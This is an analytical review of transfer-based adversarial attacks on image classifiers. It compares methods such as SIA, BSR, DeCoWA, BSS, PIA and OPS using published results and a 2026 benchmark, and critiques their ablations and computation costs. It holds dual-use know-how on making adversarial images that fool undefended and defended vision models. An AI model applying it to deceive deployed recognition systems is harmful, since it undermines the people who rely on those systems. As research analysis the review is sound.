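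A rearranging operation changes where a pixel's gradient comes from without weakening it. A pixel from the left edge of a block may get its gradient from the right edge in one copy and from the middle in another. The other operations weaken or filter the gradient. It is zero for a pixel that dropout removes or that noise turns white, and the DCT operation removes fine detail from both the block and the gradient.

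### The full attack

SIA runs inside MI-FGSM, although Wang and colleagues note that it can be added to any gradient-based attack. In each of T = 10 iterations, it makes N = 20 copies of the current image, applies different random operations to each, and uses their average gradient in the MI-FGSM update. The attack therefore takes 200 gradient evaluations, the same as SSA. It uses the usual budget of 16 and decay factor of 1.

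SIA resembles AutoAugment, a method for training better classifiers that also alters images with a set of standard operations. But AutoAugment applies two operations in succession to the whole image and must first search for a good policy for each dataset. SIA draws its operations at random, so it needs no search.

### Do more diverse copies transfer better?

Wang and colleagues assume that examples transfer better when the copies are more diverse, provided that the changes don't harm the meaning of the image. To test this, they measured how far five earlier transformations move an image, using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS compares the features that a network, here SqueezeNet, extracts from two images:

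LPIPS(x, x̂) = (1 / HW) · Σ ‖z − ẑ‖₂

Here z and ẑ are the features of the original and the copy at the same position in the same layer, the sum runs over all positions and layers, and H and W are the height and width. Despite the name, a higher value means less similarity.

The table shows the average LPIPS over 1,000 images. The success rates are for attacks on Inception-v3 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The last column gives the number of gradients per iteration.

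| Attack | LPIPS | Success rate (%) | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 0.25 | 57.4 | 1 |
| DIM | 0.43 | 77.6 | 1 |
| SIM | 0.48 | 79.3 | 5 |
| SSA | 0.54 | 80.6 | 20 |
| Admix | 0.73 | 83.6 | 15 |

The two rankings are identical, and SSA falls between SIM and Admix on both measures. But most of the range in success comes from TIM, which is 20 points behind DIM, while the other four are within 6 points of one another. TIM is also unusual because it only blurs the gradient, so the LPIPS of a shifted image measures a change the attack doesn't make.

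The number of gradients also rises with LPIPS, from 1 for TIM and DIM to 15 or 20 for Admix and SSA, so some of the increase in success may be due to averaging. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger transformations need more copies because they make the gradient less stable. This is reasonable, but the table can't show how much of the increase comes from averaging and how much from the transformations. Running all five methods with the same number of copies would separate the two effects.

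The ranking also holds up poorly in other comparisons. In the paper's larger comparison, SSA was the strongest of the earlier attacks in most cases, ahead of Admix, which has a much higher LPIPS. When the surrogate was a transformer, even DIM beat Admix, although DIM used one copy and Admix used fifteen. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also tests attacks on Inception-v3, the same victim, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SSA scored 83.1%, 15 points ahead of Admix, and DIM beat SIM. LPIPS seems to distinguish weak transformations from strong ones, but it is a poor guide to which strong transformation works best.

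One reason may be that LPIPS measures the distance between the original and a copy, not the diversity of the copies. Twenty identical negatives of a photograph would be far from the original, yet averaging their gradients would be no better than using one. Measuring LPIPS between pairs of copies would fit the assumption better. Wang and colleagues also give no LPIPS value for SIA, so the table doesn't show whether SIA's copies are more diverse than those of SSA or Admix.

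The condition that a transformation must preserve the image's meaning also makes the assumption hard to test. If a highly diverse transformation produces adversarial examples that transfer badly, one can always say that it harmed the meaning. A real test has to measure that harm separately, for instance by checking how often several networks still classify the transformed copies correctly.

### The results from 2023

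Wang and colleagues tested SIA on eight normally trained networks, both convolutional ones such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 and transformers such as ViT and Swin. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. Each network served in turn as the surrogate. They compared SIA with TIM, DIM, Admix, SSA and DEM, each combined with MI-FGSM. DEM is a version of DIM that averages over five sizes of the image.

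SIA beat the runner-up by 14.3 percentage points on average, and by at least 2.8 on every model. The runner-up was usually SSA, which uses as many gradients as SIA, so extra computation can't account for most of this lead. Extra computation could explain some of SIA's lead over DIM, which uses a twentieth as many gradients. In the 2026 benchmark, SIA's average is 71.1%.

The lead was smaller when Wang and colleagues combined each attack with a method that exploits the surrogate's architecture. SIA led by an average of 3.3 points with SGM, which takes more of the gradient from a ResNet's skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), and by 3.6 points with LinBP, which makes the backward pass more linear. These experiments used only ResNet-18 as the surrogate, whereas the 14.3-point lead covers all eight surrogates, so the drop isn't entirely due to the added methods. All the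 attacks also did much better with SGM or LinBP, which leaves less room for a lead.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the convolutional networks together and tested the examples on the transformers, and vice versa. SIA succeeded at least 88.3% of the time on every victim model and beat the next-best attack by 6.5 percentage points. Examples made on the convolutional networks fooled ViT 94.9% of the time and Swin 99.3%.

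Those last two figures depend heavily on the use of several surrogates. Liu and colleagues ran SIA with 21 copies and a single convolutional surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled ViT 48.0% of the time and Swin 76.7% of the time. With DenseNet-121, the rates were 53.3% and 82.6%. An attacker with only one convolutional network should expect results closer to these.

The same caution applies to the tests on defences, where Wang and colleagues made the examples on all eight networks at once, a setting very favourable to the attacker. SIA fooled a classifier protected by randomised smoothing 78.2% of the time. It fooled eight other defences at least 89.9% of the time, including JPEG compression, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 and the neural representation purifier, a network that cleans images before classification. SIA did better than the other five attacks.

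### Which parts of SIA matter?

For the ablations, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-18 and measured their success rates on the other seven networks. MI-FGSM alone averaged 59.7%, and SIA with all ten operations averaged 92.1%.

Every version of SIA that used only one kind of operation beat MI-FGSM. The weakest, which used DCT, scored 67.3%. Adding a second operation improved the results further. This supports the diversity assumption up to a point, since two operations allow more varied copies than one.

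The DCT result is harder to reconcile with it. That operation has no random setting, so when every block gets it, the 20 copies differ only in where the cuts fall. They must be very similar, yet the attack gained 7.6 points over MI-FGSM. The gain may come from the filtering itself or from the artificial edges between blocks. Applying the filter to the whole image, without cuts, would show which.

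Removing one operation at a time had a small effect.

| Operation removed | Success rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | – |
| Rotation | 88.3 | 3.8 |
| Horizontal flip | 88.4 | 3.7 |
| Vertical shift | 89.7 | 2.4 |
| Horizontal shift | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| Vertical flip | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| Scaling | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| DCT | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| Resizing | 90.2 | 1.9 |
| Noise | 90.6 | 1.5 |
| Dropout | 90.7 | 1.4 |

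No single operation is essential, because the other nine still produce varied copies. Removing an operation that rearranges pixels caused an average loss of 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 points for one that changes their values. The differences are small and come from one surrogate, so this is only a hint that moving content around within a block helps more than altering it. Frequency filtering, the one SIA operation that resembles SSA, is no more important than scaling.

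Rotation matters most, which is a little surprising because a half turn is the same as a horizontal flip followed by a vertical one. But each block gets only one operation per copy, so the two flips can't be combined to produce a half turn.

To test whether the blocks help, Wang and colleagues compared SIA with a version that applies nine random operations to the whole image. This version beat MI-FGSM but did consistently worse than SIA. The comparison isn't quite fair, because every pixel in the whole-image version goes through nine operations instead of one. If the operations build up, each copy has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of having noise added to the entire image at least once, and repeated scaling can make it very dark. Some of this version's weaker results may come from this damage rather than from the lack of blocks.

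Varying s gives a better comparison, because at s = 1 SIA applies a single operation to the whole image and everything else stays the same. Wang and colleagues tried s from 1 to 5, and the attack's success rate rose until s = 3 and then fell slightly. Working in blocks therefore helps, even when each pixel goes through only one operation.

### Diversity against gradient noise

Wang and colleagues explain the peak at s = 3 as a trade-off. More blocks make the copies more diverse, but they also make the gradients differ more from copy to copy. Averaging over more copies reduces the effect of these differences. Success on every victim was lowest with one copy (N = 1), rose until N = 20, and did not improve from there to N = 30, the largest number they tried.

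Simple statistics show how the two settings interact. Suppose a pixel's gradient varies across copies with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average over N independent copies has the same mean but a standard deviation of σ/√N. The attack follows only the sign of this average, so the quality of each step depends on how often the average has the same sign as m.

For example, suppose the gradients are normally distributed with m = 1 and σ = 4. One copy gives the right sign 60% of the time, twenty copies 87%, and thirty 91%. If more blocks raise σ to 6, twenty copies give the right sign only 77% of the time, and reaching 87% takes 45 copies. So a more diverse transformation can do worse at a fixed N even if its mean gradient is a better guide to other networks.

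But the mean gradient might also get worse. With 25 blocks, the copies may be so broken up that the surrogate no longer recognises them. Averaging over more copies would then only give a more precise estimate of a less useful direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline above s = 3 to variance, but the curve for s fits either explanation. Running s = 5 with 50 or 100 copies would help distinguish them, because the decline would disappear only if variance were the cause.

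Later measurements suggest that SIA keeps improving beyond 20 copies. Liu and colleagues ran SIA and four other attacks with between 10 and 401 copies, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and found that success kept rising for all five. This doesn't necessarily contradict the plateau that Wang and colleagues saw. Going from 20 copies to 30 reduces the standard deviation by only 18%, so a slow improvement would be easy to miss over that range. The best number of blocks may therefore depend on the number of copies, and s = 3 may be too low for an attacker who can use several hundred.

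## Does the layout of the image have to be preserved?

BSR, which moves the blocks of an image, averages 74.0% in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, compared with 71.1% for SIA, which leaves them in place. SIA is based on the assumption that a network, like a person, recognises a picture partly by how its parts are arranged. If so, moving the blocks should make an attack transfer worse, which is the opposite of this result.

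BSR changes the order of the parts of an image, so a dog's head may end up behind its tail. Three other attacks bend, stretch or tilt the image. This changes only the distances between parts, so the head stays in front of the body. Both kinds of change alter the structure as SIA defines it, which is the relative positions of the block centres.

### Shuffling and rotating the blocks

In each iteration, BSR makes 20 copies of the current image. For each copy, it:

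1. cuts the image at random positions into n × n blocks, with n = 2 by default;
2. shuffles the blocks;
3. rotates each block by a random angle between −24° and 24°, cuts off whatever sticks out and fills the gaps with zeros.

```
original    shuffled
 A  B        D  A
 C  D        B  C
```

The rest of the attack, including the 200 gradient evaluations, is the same as in SIA.

In the BSR paper, Wang and colleagues start from attention heatmaps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a network's prediction. They found that adversarial examples made with earlier transformations produced different heatmaps on the surrogate and the victim, and suspected that this limited transfer. Attacking several networks at once would average over their different heatmaps, but an attacker with only one network needs copies of the image that make that network rely on different regions.

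Shuffling has this effect. When Wang and colleagues moved the pieces of a shuffled image's heatmap back to their original places, the result still differed from the original image's heatmap. They also considered hiding parts of the object, but a hidden block has no useful gradient. MaskBlock, an attack that hides blocks, averages 41.8% on the benchmark, only 3.5 points more than MI-FGSM alone, which supports their choice.

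The evidence about heatmaps consists of example pictures, in which BSR's adversarial examples produce more similar heatmaps on Inception-v4 and Inception-v3 than those of other attacks. Wang and colleagues don't measure this agreement over the whole test set. They also argue that shuffling varies the heatmaps more than switching networks does, so a perturbation that works on all the shuffled copies should work on other networks too. This only follows if shuffling varies the heatmaps in the same ways as switching networks.

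With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, BSR averaged 93.8% on three normally trained victims and 45.3% on three adversarially trained ones. Admix, which used 15 copies where BSR used 20, averaged 79.0% and 32.1%. The comparison didn't include SSA or SIA.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues rotated the blocks without shuffling them, shuffled them without rotating them, and did both. Each operation alone beat MI-FGSM, and the combination did best. Adding the shuffle to the rotation changes only the order of the blocks, so breaking the layout improved transfer here. However, four slightly rotated blocks don't give very varied copies, so almost any further change might have helped. Adding a shuffle to SIA, whose copies already vary a great deal, would be a stricter test.

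BSR's transfer was worst with a single block and fell when n rose above 3. It improved as the maximum angle increased from 6° to 24°, then declined up to 180°, the largest angle tried. Half turns were the most useful operation in SIA's ablation, but SIA turns only about one block in ten, while BSR rotates every block in every copy.

SIA also shuffles content within each block it shifts, because wrapping the pixels around effectively cuts the block in two and swaps the pieces. This keeps the image's coarse layout but disturbs its finer layout, while BSR, with its four large blocks, does roughly the opposite.

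### Elastic warping

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, introduced DeCoWA, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. An elastic warp has the general form

T(x)(p) = x(p + v(p))

The pixel at position p in the copy takes its value from position p + v(p) in the original. The displacement v varies smoothly, so neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts, and the parts of the image keep their order unless the warp is strong enough to fold it.

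A random warp can still distort an object severely, so DeCoWA limits the warp's strength and direction with what Lin and colleagues call an adaptive control strategy. They aimed to transfer adversarial examples between convolutional networks and transformers, and they also tested the attack on video and audio recognition.

In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as surrogate, DeCoWA fooled ViT 59.8% of the time, more often than BSR (54.3%) or SIA (50.0%). On the other three transformers it did worse than both. It also fooled the surrogate only 92.6% of the time, while BSR and SIA each reached at least 99%. DIM has a similar weakness when it transforms every copy.

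### Stretching and shrinking blocks

Block stretch and shrink (BSS), which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2025, cuts the image into three columns and three rows, then stretches some and shrinks others while keeping the total size the same. Suppose an image 224 pixels wide has columns of 80, 64 and 80 pixels, and the attack draws the factors 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from its range of 0.25 to 0.75. Multiplying each width by its factor gives 24, 32 and 56 pixels, and doubling these to fill the image gives columns of 48, 64 and 112.

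Liu and colleagues describe this effect, but their printed formula produces a different one. It first divides the factors by their sum, which gives columns of 16, 21 and 37 pixels. A correction step meant for rounding errors then adds the missing 150 pixels to the largest blocks. If the code follows the formula, many copies consist mostly of one enlarged block.

To protect the content, each cut must be at least 35 pixels from the edge and 40 from the other cut. This limit rules out the narrow strips that SIA's unconstrained cuts often produce. Liu and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 30 copies. The averages below cover the other ten networks, five convolutional and five transformers.

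| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 39.7 |
| Columns or rows only, unconstrained cuts | 82.2 |
| Columns or rows only, constrained cuts | 81.8 |
| Both, unconstrained cuts | 83.6 |
| Both, constrained cuts (BSS) | 89.6 |

The limit adds 6 points when the attack works in both directions and nothing when it works in one. All four versions keep the blocks in order, so preserving that order can't explain the gain, which probably comes from avoiding small blocks. These carry little recognisable content, and cutting in both directions produces them more often than cutting in one.

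### Changing the viewpoint

The perspective-invariant attack (PIA) alters the whole image at once, as if the camera had moved. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, move the four corners of the image at random and solve for the transformation that carries the old corners to the new ones. A point (u, v) moves to

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

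v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

The four corners give eight equations for the eight unknown values of h. For example, suppose u and v run from 0 to 1 across and down the image, with h₁₁ = 1.25, h₂₂ = 1, h₃₁ = 0.25 and the other five zero. The left half of the picture then fills 56% of the width, and the right edge shrinks to 80% of its height, like a wall seen from near its left end. The transformation keeps straight lines straight and the parts of the image in the same order.

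Each corner may move by up to 30% of the image's width and height. Four independently placed corners form a parallelogram only about once in 70,000 draws, so this method alone would hardly ever produce a simple shift or stretch. PIA therefore places the corners independently only 40% of the time and otherwise draws simpler transformations, including shifts.

With ResNet-50 as surrogate, PIA averaged 82.9% over eight networks, including the surrogate itself. It clearly beat the block methods but only narrowly beat SID, a 2025 attack based on resizing and padding, which reached 82.2%. Another table in the paper lists only 63.2% for PIA with the same surrogate. Liang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from using a single copy instead of 20.

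### Does keeping the layout make a difference?

The benchmark offers a common basis for SIA, BSR and DeCoWA. These are success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as surrogate.

| Attack | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers | Five defences | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90.0 | 74.2 | 51.7 | 71.1 |
| BSR | 94.4 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| DeCoWA | 96.9 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 |

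BSR beats SIA on all twelve victims and defences, so good transfer doesn't require preserving the layout. But these results don't show that breaking the layout helps, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. SIA uses nine blocks and BSR four, and SIA sometimes darkens, blurs or adds noise to its blocks, while BSR only moves and rotates them. Any of these differences could account for a 3-point gap.

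The choice of surrogate could also explain them. Liang and colleagues ran the same attacks on four surrogates and got the following average success rates over eight networks.

| Surrogate | SIA | BSR | DeCoWA | PIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

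Of the three older attacks, SIA ranks first on two surrogates and last on the other two. Over all four, SIA averages 75.8%, BSR 76.1% and DeCoWA 77.0%. Liang and colleagues describe SIA as a shuffling method, but its published version leaves the blocks in place. If their code shuffles the blocks, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of layout.

Liu and colleagues' results at first seem to favour preserving the layout. They gave every attack 21 copies and tested it on ten victims.

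| Surrogate | BSR | DeCoWA | SIA | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 90.5 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, SIA beats BSR by 12 points on Inception-v3 and 5 on DenseNet-121. Liang and colleagues also found SIA ahead on these two surrogates, but by only 3.3 and 0.9 points. The larger gaps may be due to the settings. Liu and colleagues report using the same number of cuts for the other methods as for BSS, which would give BSR nine shuffled blocks instead of its usual four and break up objects much more.

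Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of layout. They replaced about half of PIA's copies with copies from another attack, keeping the total at 20. SIA's copies raised the average from 82.9% to 83.6%, and BSR's raised it to 83.4%. The two attacks helped almost equally, even though only BSR is designed to reorder the picture.

### How much distortion can the surrogate tolerate?

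Wang and colleagues report that Inception-v3 correctly classified about 86.8% of images transformed by BSR. The surrogate can therefore recognise most pictures without their original layout, at least when the blocks are large. With only four blocks, a single block often contains a whole head or wheel, and if every order is equally likely, one shuffle in 24 leaves all the blocks in place.

This is the only such measurement for the attacks compared here. BSR's figure is for a single setting, and Liu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues show no recognition rates for their own copies. The effect of distortion on transfer is better documented. Liang and colleagues varied how far PIA's corners could move, with ResNet-50 as surrogate:

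| Largest corner movement (% of width and height) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76.2 |
| 15 | 79.6 |
| 30 | 82.9 |
| 40 | 80.9 |
| 45 | 78.1 |

BSR shows the same rise and fall as its rotation angle increases. Loss of recognition would explain the fall, plausibly because a few unrecognisable copies could dominate the average gradient early in the attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the network's output for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives that class. A copy with p = 0.99 therefore has a gradient of size 0.01 at that output, while a copy with p = 0.1 has one of size 0.9.

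But the decline could also come from noisier gradients, as with SIA when it uses too many blocks. Wang and colleagues attribute BSR's decline at high n to this noise, while Liang and colleagues attribute it to poorer gradients from heavily distorted views. To help separate the explanations, one could record the surrogate's accuracy on transformed clean images at each setting and repeat the attack with several times as many copies.

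Different kinds of distortion also seem to count toward a single limit. In a later attack called FRO, Liu and colleagues combined the stretching from BSS with a tilt similar to a change of viewpoint. A maximum tilt of 30° worked well alone, but they reduced it to 15° in the combination to avoid excessive distortion. Even at 15°, adding the tilt didn't improve on BSS. On the nine victims that appear in both sets of results, FRO averaged 82.9% and BSS 83.5% with Inception-v3 as surrogate. With DenseNet-121, the averages were 88.8% for FRO and 89.9% for BSS.

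BSR worked best at a setting where Inception-v3 misclassified about one in eight of the transformed copies. Smaller rotations presumably made the copies easier to recognise, but the resulting adversarial examples transferred less well.

### Layout, recognition or local change

Preserving the layout is the least well supported of the three explanations. BSR breaks the layout and does about as well as SIA. BSS and PIA change the distances that SIA preserves, and both do better than SIA. The idea that the content must stay recognisable to the surrogate fits the results more closely, including the gain from BSS's limit on cuts, but the evidence is indirect because almost nobody has measured whether the surrogate still recognises the content.

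Whether local transformations work better than global ones is harder to judge. The benchmark recommends local ones, and SIA and BSR both improve when they work on several blocks instead of one. But style transfer, which is applied to the whole image, averages 73.0% in the same benchmark, between SIA and BSR. PIA also beats all three local attacks in its own tests without cutting up the image.

Averaging over shifted copies of the image achieves about nine-tenths of SIA's gain over MI-FGSM, even though shifting is a very simple global change. It moves every part equally and leaves the layout intact apart from what falls outside the frame. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a version of PIA that only shifts the image averaged 73.6%, compared with 49.5% for MI-FGSM and 76.0% for SIA.

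Changing different parts of the image by different amounts seems to help further. A perspective transform does this by enlarging one side of the picture and shrinking the other. When Liang and colleagues set h₃₁ and h₃₂ to zero, so that every part was stretched in the same way, the average fell from 80.7% to 77.0%. This uneven change may be what PIA has in common with the block methods.

But uneven change isn't enough by itself. Liang and colleagues also tried two more flexible warps, each at its best strength. A thin-plate spline, which bends the image smoothly between nine movable points, stayed below 75%, and an elastic warp stayed below 70%. They attribute these results to bent lines and distorted objects. Straight lines can't be essential, because BSR breaks every line that crosses a cut and still reached 77.1% with the same surrogate. DeCoWA also bends the image but controls the warp,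 and it reached 77.2%, so limiting the damage to objects probably matters more than keeping lines straight.

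## Do the gains survive a comparison on equal terms?

Under the same settings, SSA and SIA both transfer far better than MI-FGSM. But SSA is hardly better than DEM, a simple extension of DIM that needs a quarter as many gradients. None of the later frequency attacks clearly improves on SSA. OPS scores highest, but it probably used much more computation than the others.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks, sorted them into six classes and tested each class under the same conditions. For the attacks discussed here, the surrogate is ResNet-50 and the test set is 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, reduced from 299 to 224 pixels square. Each attack has a budget of 16 and takes ten steps of 1.6. Attacks that transform the image run on top of MI-FGSM unless they change the optimisation procedure itself.

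Each adversarial example is tested on thirteen models. Eight are normally trained: four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four transformers. The other five are defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing and three systems that clean the image before classifying it.

The published averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. This raises the averages and slightly narrows the gaps between attacks, so the last column below excludes the surrogate. The figures are success rates in per cent.

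| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| MFI | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| DEM | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| SSA | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| FGSRA | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| SIA | 71.1 | 68.8 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| DeCoWA | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 |

SSA adds 30 points to MI-FGSM's average and SIA adds 33, so both methods clearly work. But SIA leads SSA by only 2.4 points on the benchmark, compared with a 14.3-point lead over the runner-up, usually SSA, in its own 2023 paper. The 2023 average used eight surrogates and only normally trained victims, while the benchmark uses one surrogate and includes defences, on which SIA does slightly worse than SSA. On the benchmark's seven normally trained victims, SIA leads by 5.4 points.

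The later frequency attacks lose most or all of their reported advantage over SSA. FGSRA, which adds the gradient of the unaltered image, is 0.1 points ahead of SSA, and MFI, which takes high frequencies from other images, is 0.9 behind. CMF, which looks ahead using low frequencies, averages 60.7%, 8 points below SSA. It beat SSA in its own paper, but with a different surrogate, Inception-v3, so CMF may depend more on the choice of surrogate than SSA does.

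Small gaps in the table mean little, so FGSRA, SSA, DEM and MFI are best regarded as tied. With 1,000 images, a success rate of about 70% on one model has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Averaging over thirteen models and using the same images for every attack make comparisons more precise, but the attacks also involve random draws, and the benchmark includes no margins of error.

The benchmark's tables don't include FSPS. Jin and colleagues' 2024 framework, TAA-Bench, contains code for ten attacks, including SSA but not FSPS or SIA, and the paper that introduces it reports no scores. The main evidence that FSPS beats SSA is therefore still the comparison in *DMS*, which has the same first author as FSPS.

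The benchmark's lead author, Xiaosen Wang, also designed SIA and co-wrote the papers on BSR, Admix and variance tuning. That gives him a stake in the results, but the ranking doesn't obviously favour his work. SIA ranks below DeCoWA, L2T, OPS and BSR, and Admix and variance tuning do much worse than DEM.

### What the extra gradients buy

The attacks need very different amounts of computation. The next table groups them by gradient evaluations per image at their original settings, with the benchmark average after each name.

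| Gradient evaluations | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 10 | MI-FGSM 38.3, DIM 49.6 |
| 50 | SIM 47.9, DEM 68.1 |
| 150 | Admix 56.6, MFI 67.8 |
| 200 | SSA 68.7, SIA 71.1, BSR 74.0 |
| 210 | Variance tuning 52.7 |

The benchmark's attacks use these amounts of computation only if its code follows the original papers. Wang and colleagues state the budget, step size and number of iterations, but give each attack's other settings, including the number of copies, only in the released code. They recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack uses, but they don't report it in their own tables.

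Extra computation can't explain most of the differences. Variance tuning uses about as many gradients as SSA but scores 16 points lower, and SIM scores lower than DIM despite using five times as many gradients. The way an attack changes its copies of an image evidently matters more than the number of copies.

DEM is the hardest comparison for SSA. It is DIM with five differently resized copies per iteration, and SSA's average is only about half a point higher with four times the computation. DEM is slightly ahead on the normally trained victims (76.4% to 75.6%) and about 3 points behind on the defences. An attacker who expects an undefended victim therefore gains nothing by using SSA's frequency changes instead of simple resizing, at least with this surrogate.

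The evidence is stronger for SIA, which beats DEM by 3 points overall and by 4.6 on normally trained victim models, though it again computes four times as many gradients. Running DEM with 20 copies, or SIA with five, would show how much of this lead comes from transforming the blocks.

Of the fifteen attacks listed after DEM in the benchmark's table of input transformations, seven have a lower average than DEM and one ties with it. Wang and colleagues blame this on papers that leave out relevant baselines. A paper that compares a new attack only with DIM, SIM and Admix can report a large gain without improving on DEM.

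### How many copies does an attack need?

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* tested DIM, SIM, Admix and SSA with between 1 and 20 copies per iteration, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. The number of copies strongly affected SIM, Admix and SSA but had little effect on DIM. DIM changes the image only slightly, so this fits the idea that stronger transformations need more averaging.

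This also suggests that DEM's more varied sizes are probably essential to its large lead over DIM, because extra copies alone should help little. In the same experiment, padding the image to three times its width, instead of the usual 1.1 times, improved DIM.

SSA did best of the four attacks, but two variants improved on its usual form. One changed only the highest 20% of frequencies and raised the average success rate by 1.84%, so good transfer doesn't require changing the whole spectrum. SSA+, which also applies scaling, dropout and noise in that band, raised the average success rate by 5.36%.

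Attacks that sample nearby images instead of transforming the current one show a similar pattern. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varied the number of samples per iteration for four such attacks, including variance tuning and GRA. Success rose sharply up to about 15 samples. Three of the four could still improve with more samples, and the paper used 20 to balance success against running time.

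Using 20 copies is a reasonable default, but it may favour milder attacks, which can level off by then while an attack with noisy gradients is still improving. Liu and colleagues found that SIA and four other attacks kept improving up to 401 copies, so the ranking at 20 may not hold for an attacker with more computing time. Comparing whole curves of success against computing time, as the paper that introduced OPS does, would avoid this problem.

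### OPS and L2T

SIA draws its transformations at random, whereas L2T (learn to transform) learns which combination to apply to each image at each iteration, adapting a technique for selecting training augmentations. L2T needs so much memory that *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* had to cut its batch size to 2 images in tests, compared with 32 for most other attacks.

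OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization) is Guo and colleagues' own attack, from 2025. It doesn't learn which transformations to use but applies many random ones. The basic transformations are common training augmentations, SIM's brightness scaling and DIM's resizing and padding, and OPS chains up to four of them together. At each iteration, it:

1. computes the gradient of the unaltered image;
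2. adds several random noise patterns to the image, one at a time, with a maximum change per pixel of between 0.5 and 3 times ε;
3. applies several random chains of transformations to each noisy image and computes the gradient for each result;
4. averages all these gradients and takes an ordinary MI-FGSM step.

With T iterations, Nₑ noise patterns and Nₚ chains for each pattern, the cost is

T · (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1)

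gradient evaluations. The default of five patterns and five chains makes 26 gradients per iteration, or 260 in all. That is only 30% more than SSA or SIA. But the paper also reports a version with ten of each, which needs 1,010 evaluations, and one with thirty of each, which needs 9,010.

The table gives average success rates, in per cent, from Guo and colleagues' tests. They used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and excluded it from the averages. They used the same public code library as the 2026 benchmark.

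| Attack | Seven normally trained victims | Eight defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | 74.7 | 55.8 |
| SIA | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| DeCoWA | 78.9 | 57.4 |
| L2T | 79.0 | 65.1 |
| OPS, 260 evaluations | 81.1 | 70.9 |
| OPS, 1,010 evaluations | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| OPS, 9,010 evaluations | 91.3 | 80.8 |

At its default settings, OPS beats SIA by just over 5 points on both groups of victim models. It also beats L2T, so learning the combination of transformations doesn't seem essential. Most of the larger gains come from extra computation. Going from 260 to 1,010 evaluations adds about 7 points, but the next ninefold increase adds only 3.

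In the 2026 benchmark, OPS leads SIA by 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the default setting. On the benchmark's four transformers, OPS leads L2T by 15.3 points. Guo and colleagues tested the same architectures and found a lead of less than 4 points with 260 evaluations per image, 12.8 with 1,010 and 17.2 with 9,010. The benchmark therefore probably ran OPS with more than a thousand evaluations per image, although its different surrogate might account for some of the gap.

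If so, the 91.2% reflects what random transformations can achieve with at least five times the usual computation, and it isn't evidence that OPS has better transformations than SIA or BSR. The missing comparison is with SIA or BSR using the same amount of computation, at 100 or more copies per iteration.

Guo and colleagues plotted success on ViT against running time and found that DIM and DEM outperform OPS when running time is short. They explain that most of OPS's transformations are less effective than DIM's resizing, which a small random sample may miss.

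### How many iterations?

Most papers use ten iterations because the MI-FGSM paper did. Dong and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 10 and found that I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They had no reason to test more iterations for those two attacks, but an attack that transforms the image gets newly transformed copies at every iteration and may keep improving beyond ten.

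In 2018, Xie and colleagues ran DIM for between 15 and 31 iterations. Transfer kept rising with more iterations, except that the version with momentum stopped improving on adversarially trained victims. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested a combination of DIM, TIM and momentum for up to 200 iterations. On undefended victims, the average success rate was 6.9% higher with 50 iterations than with ten. On defended victims, the success rate rose and then fell as the number of iterations increased.

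In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran most attacks for 200 iterations but ran MI-FGSM and two others for ten, because those three perform worse with more iterations.

Ten steps may be too few for an attack that has no momentum to steady its direction. At 1.6 per step, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if every step moves it in the same direction. One step the other way leaves it at 12.8, and two leave it at 9.6, so the attack needs more steps to use its whole budget.

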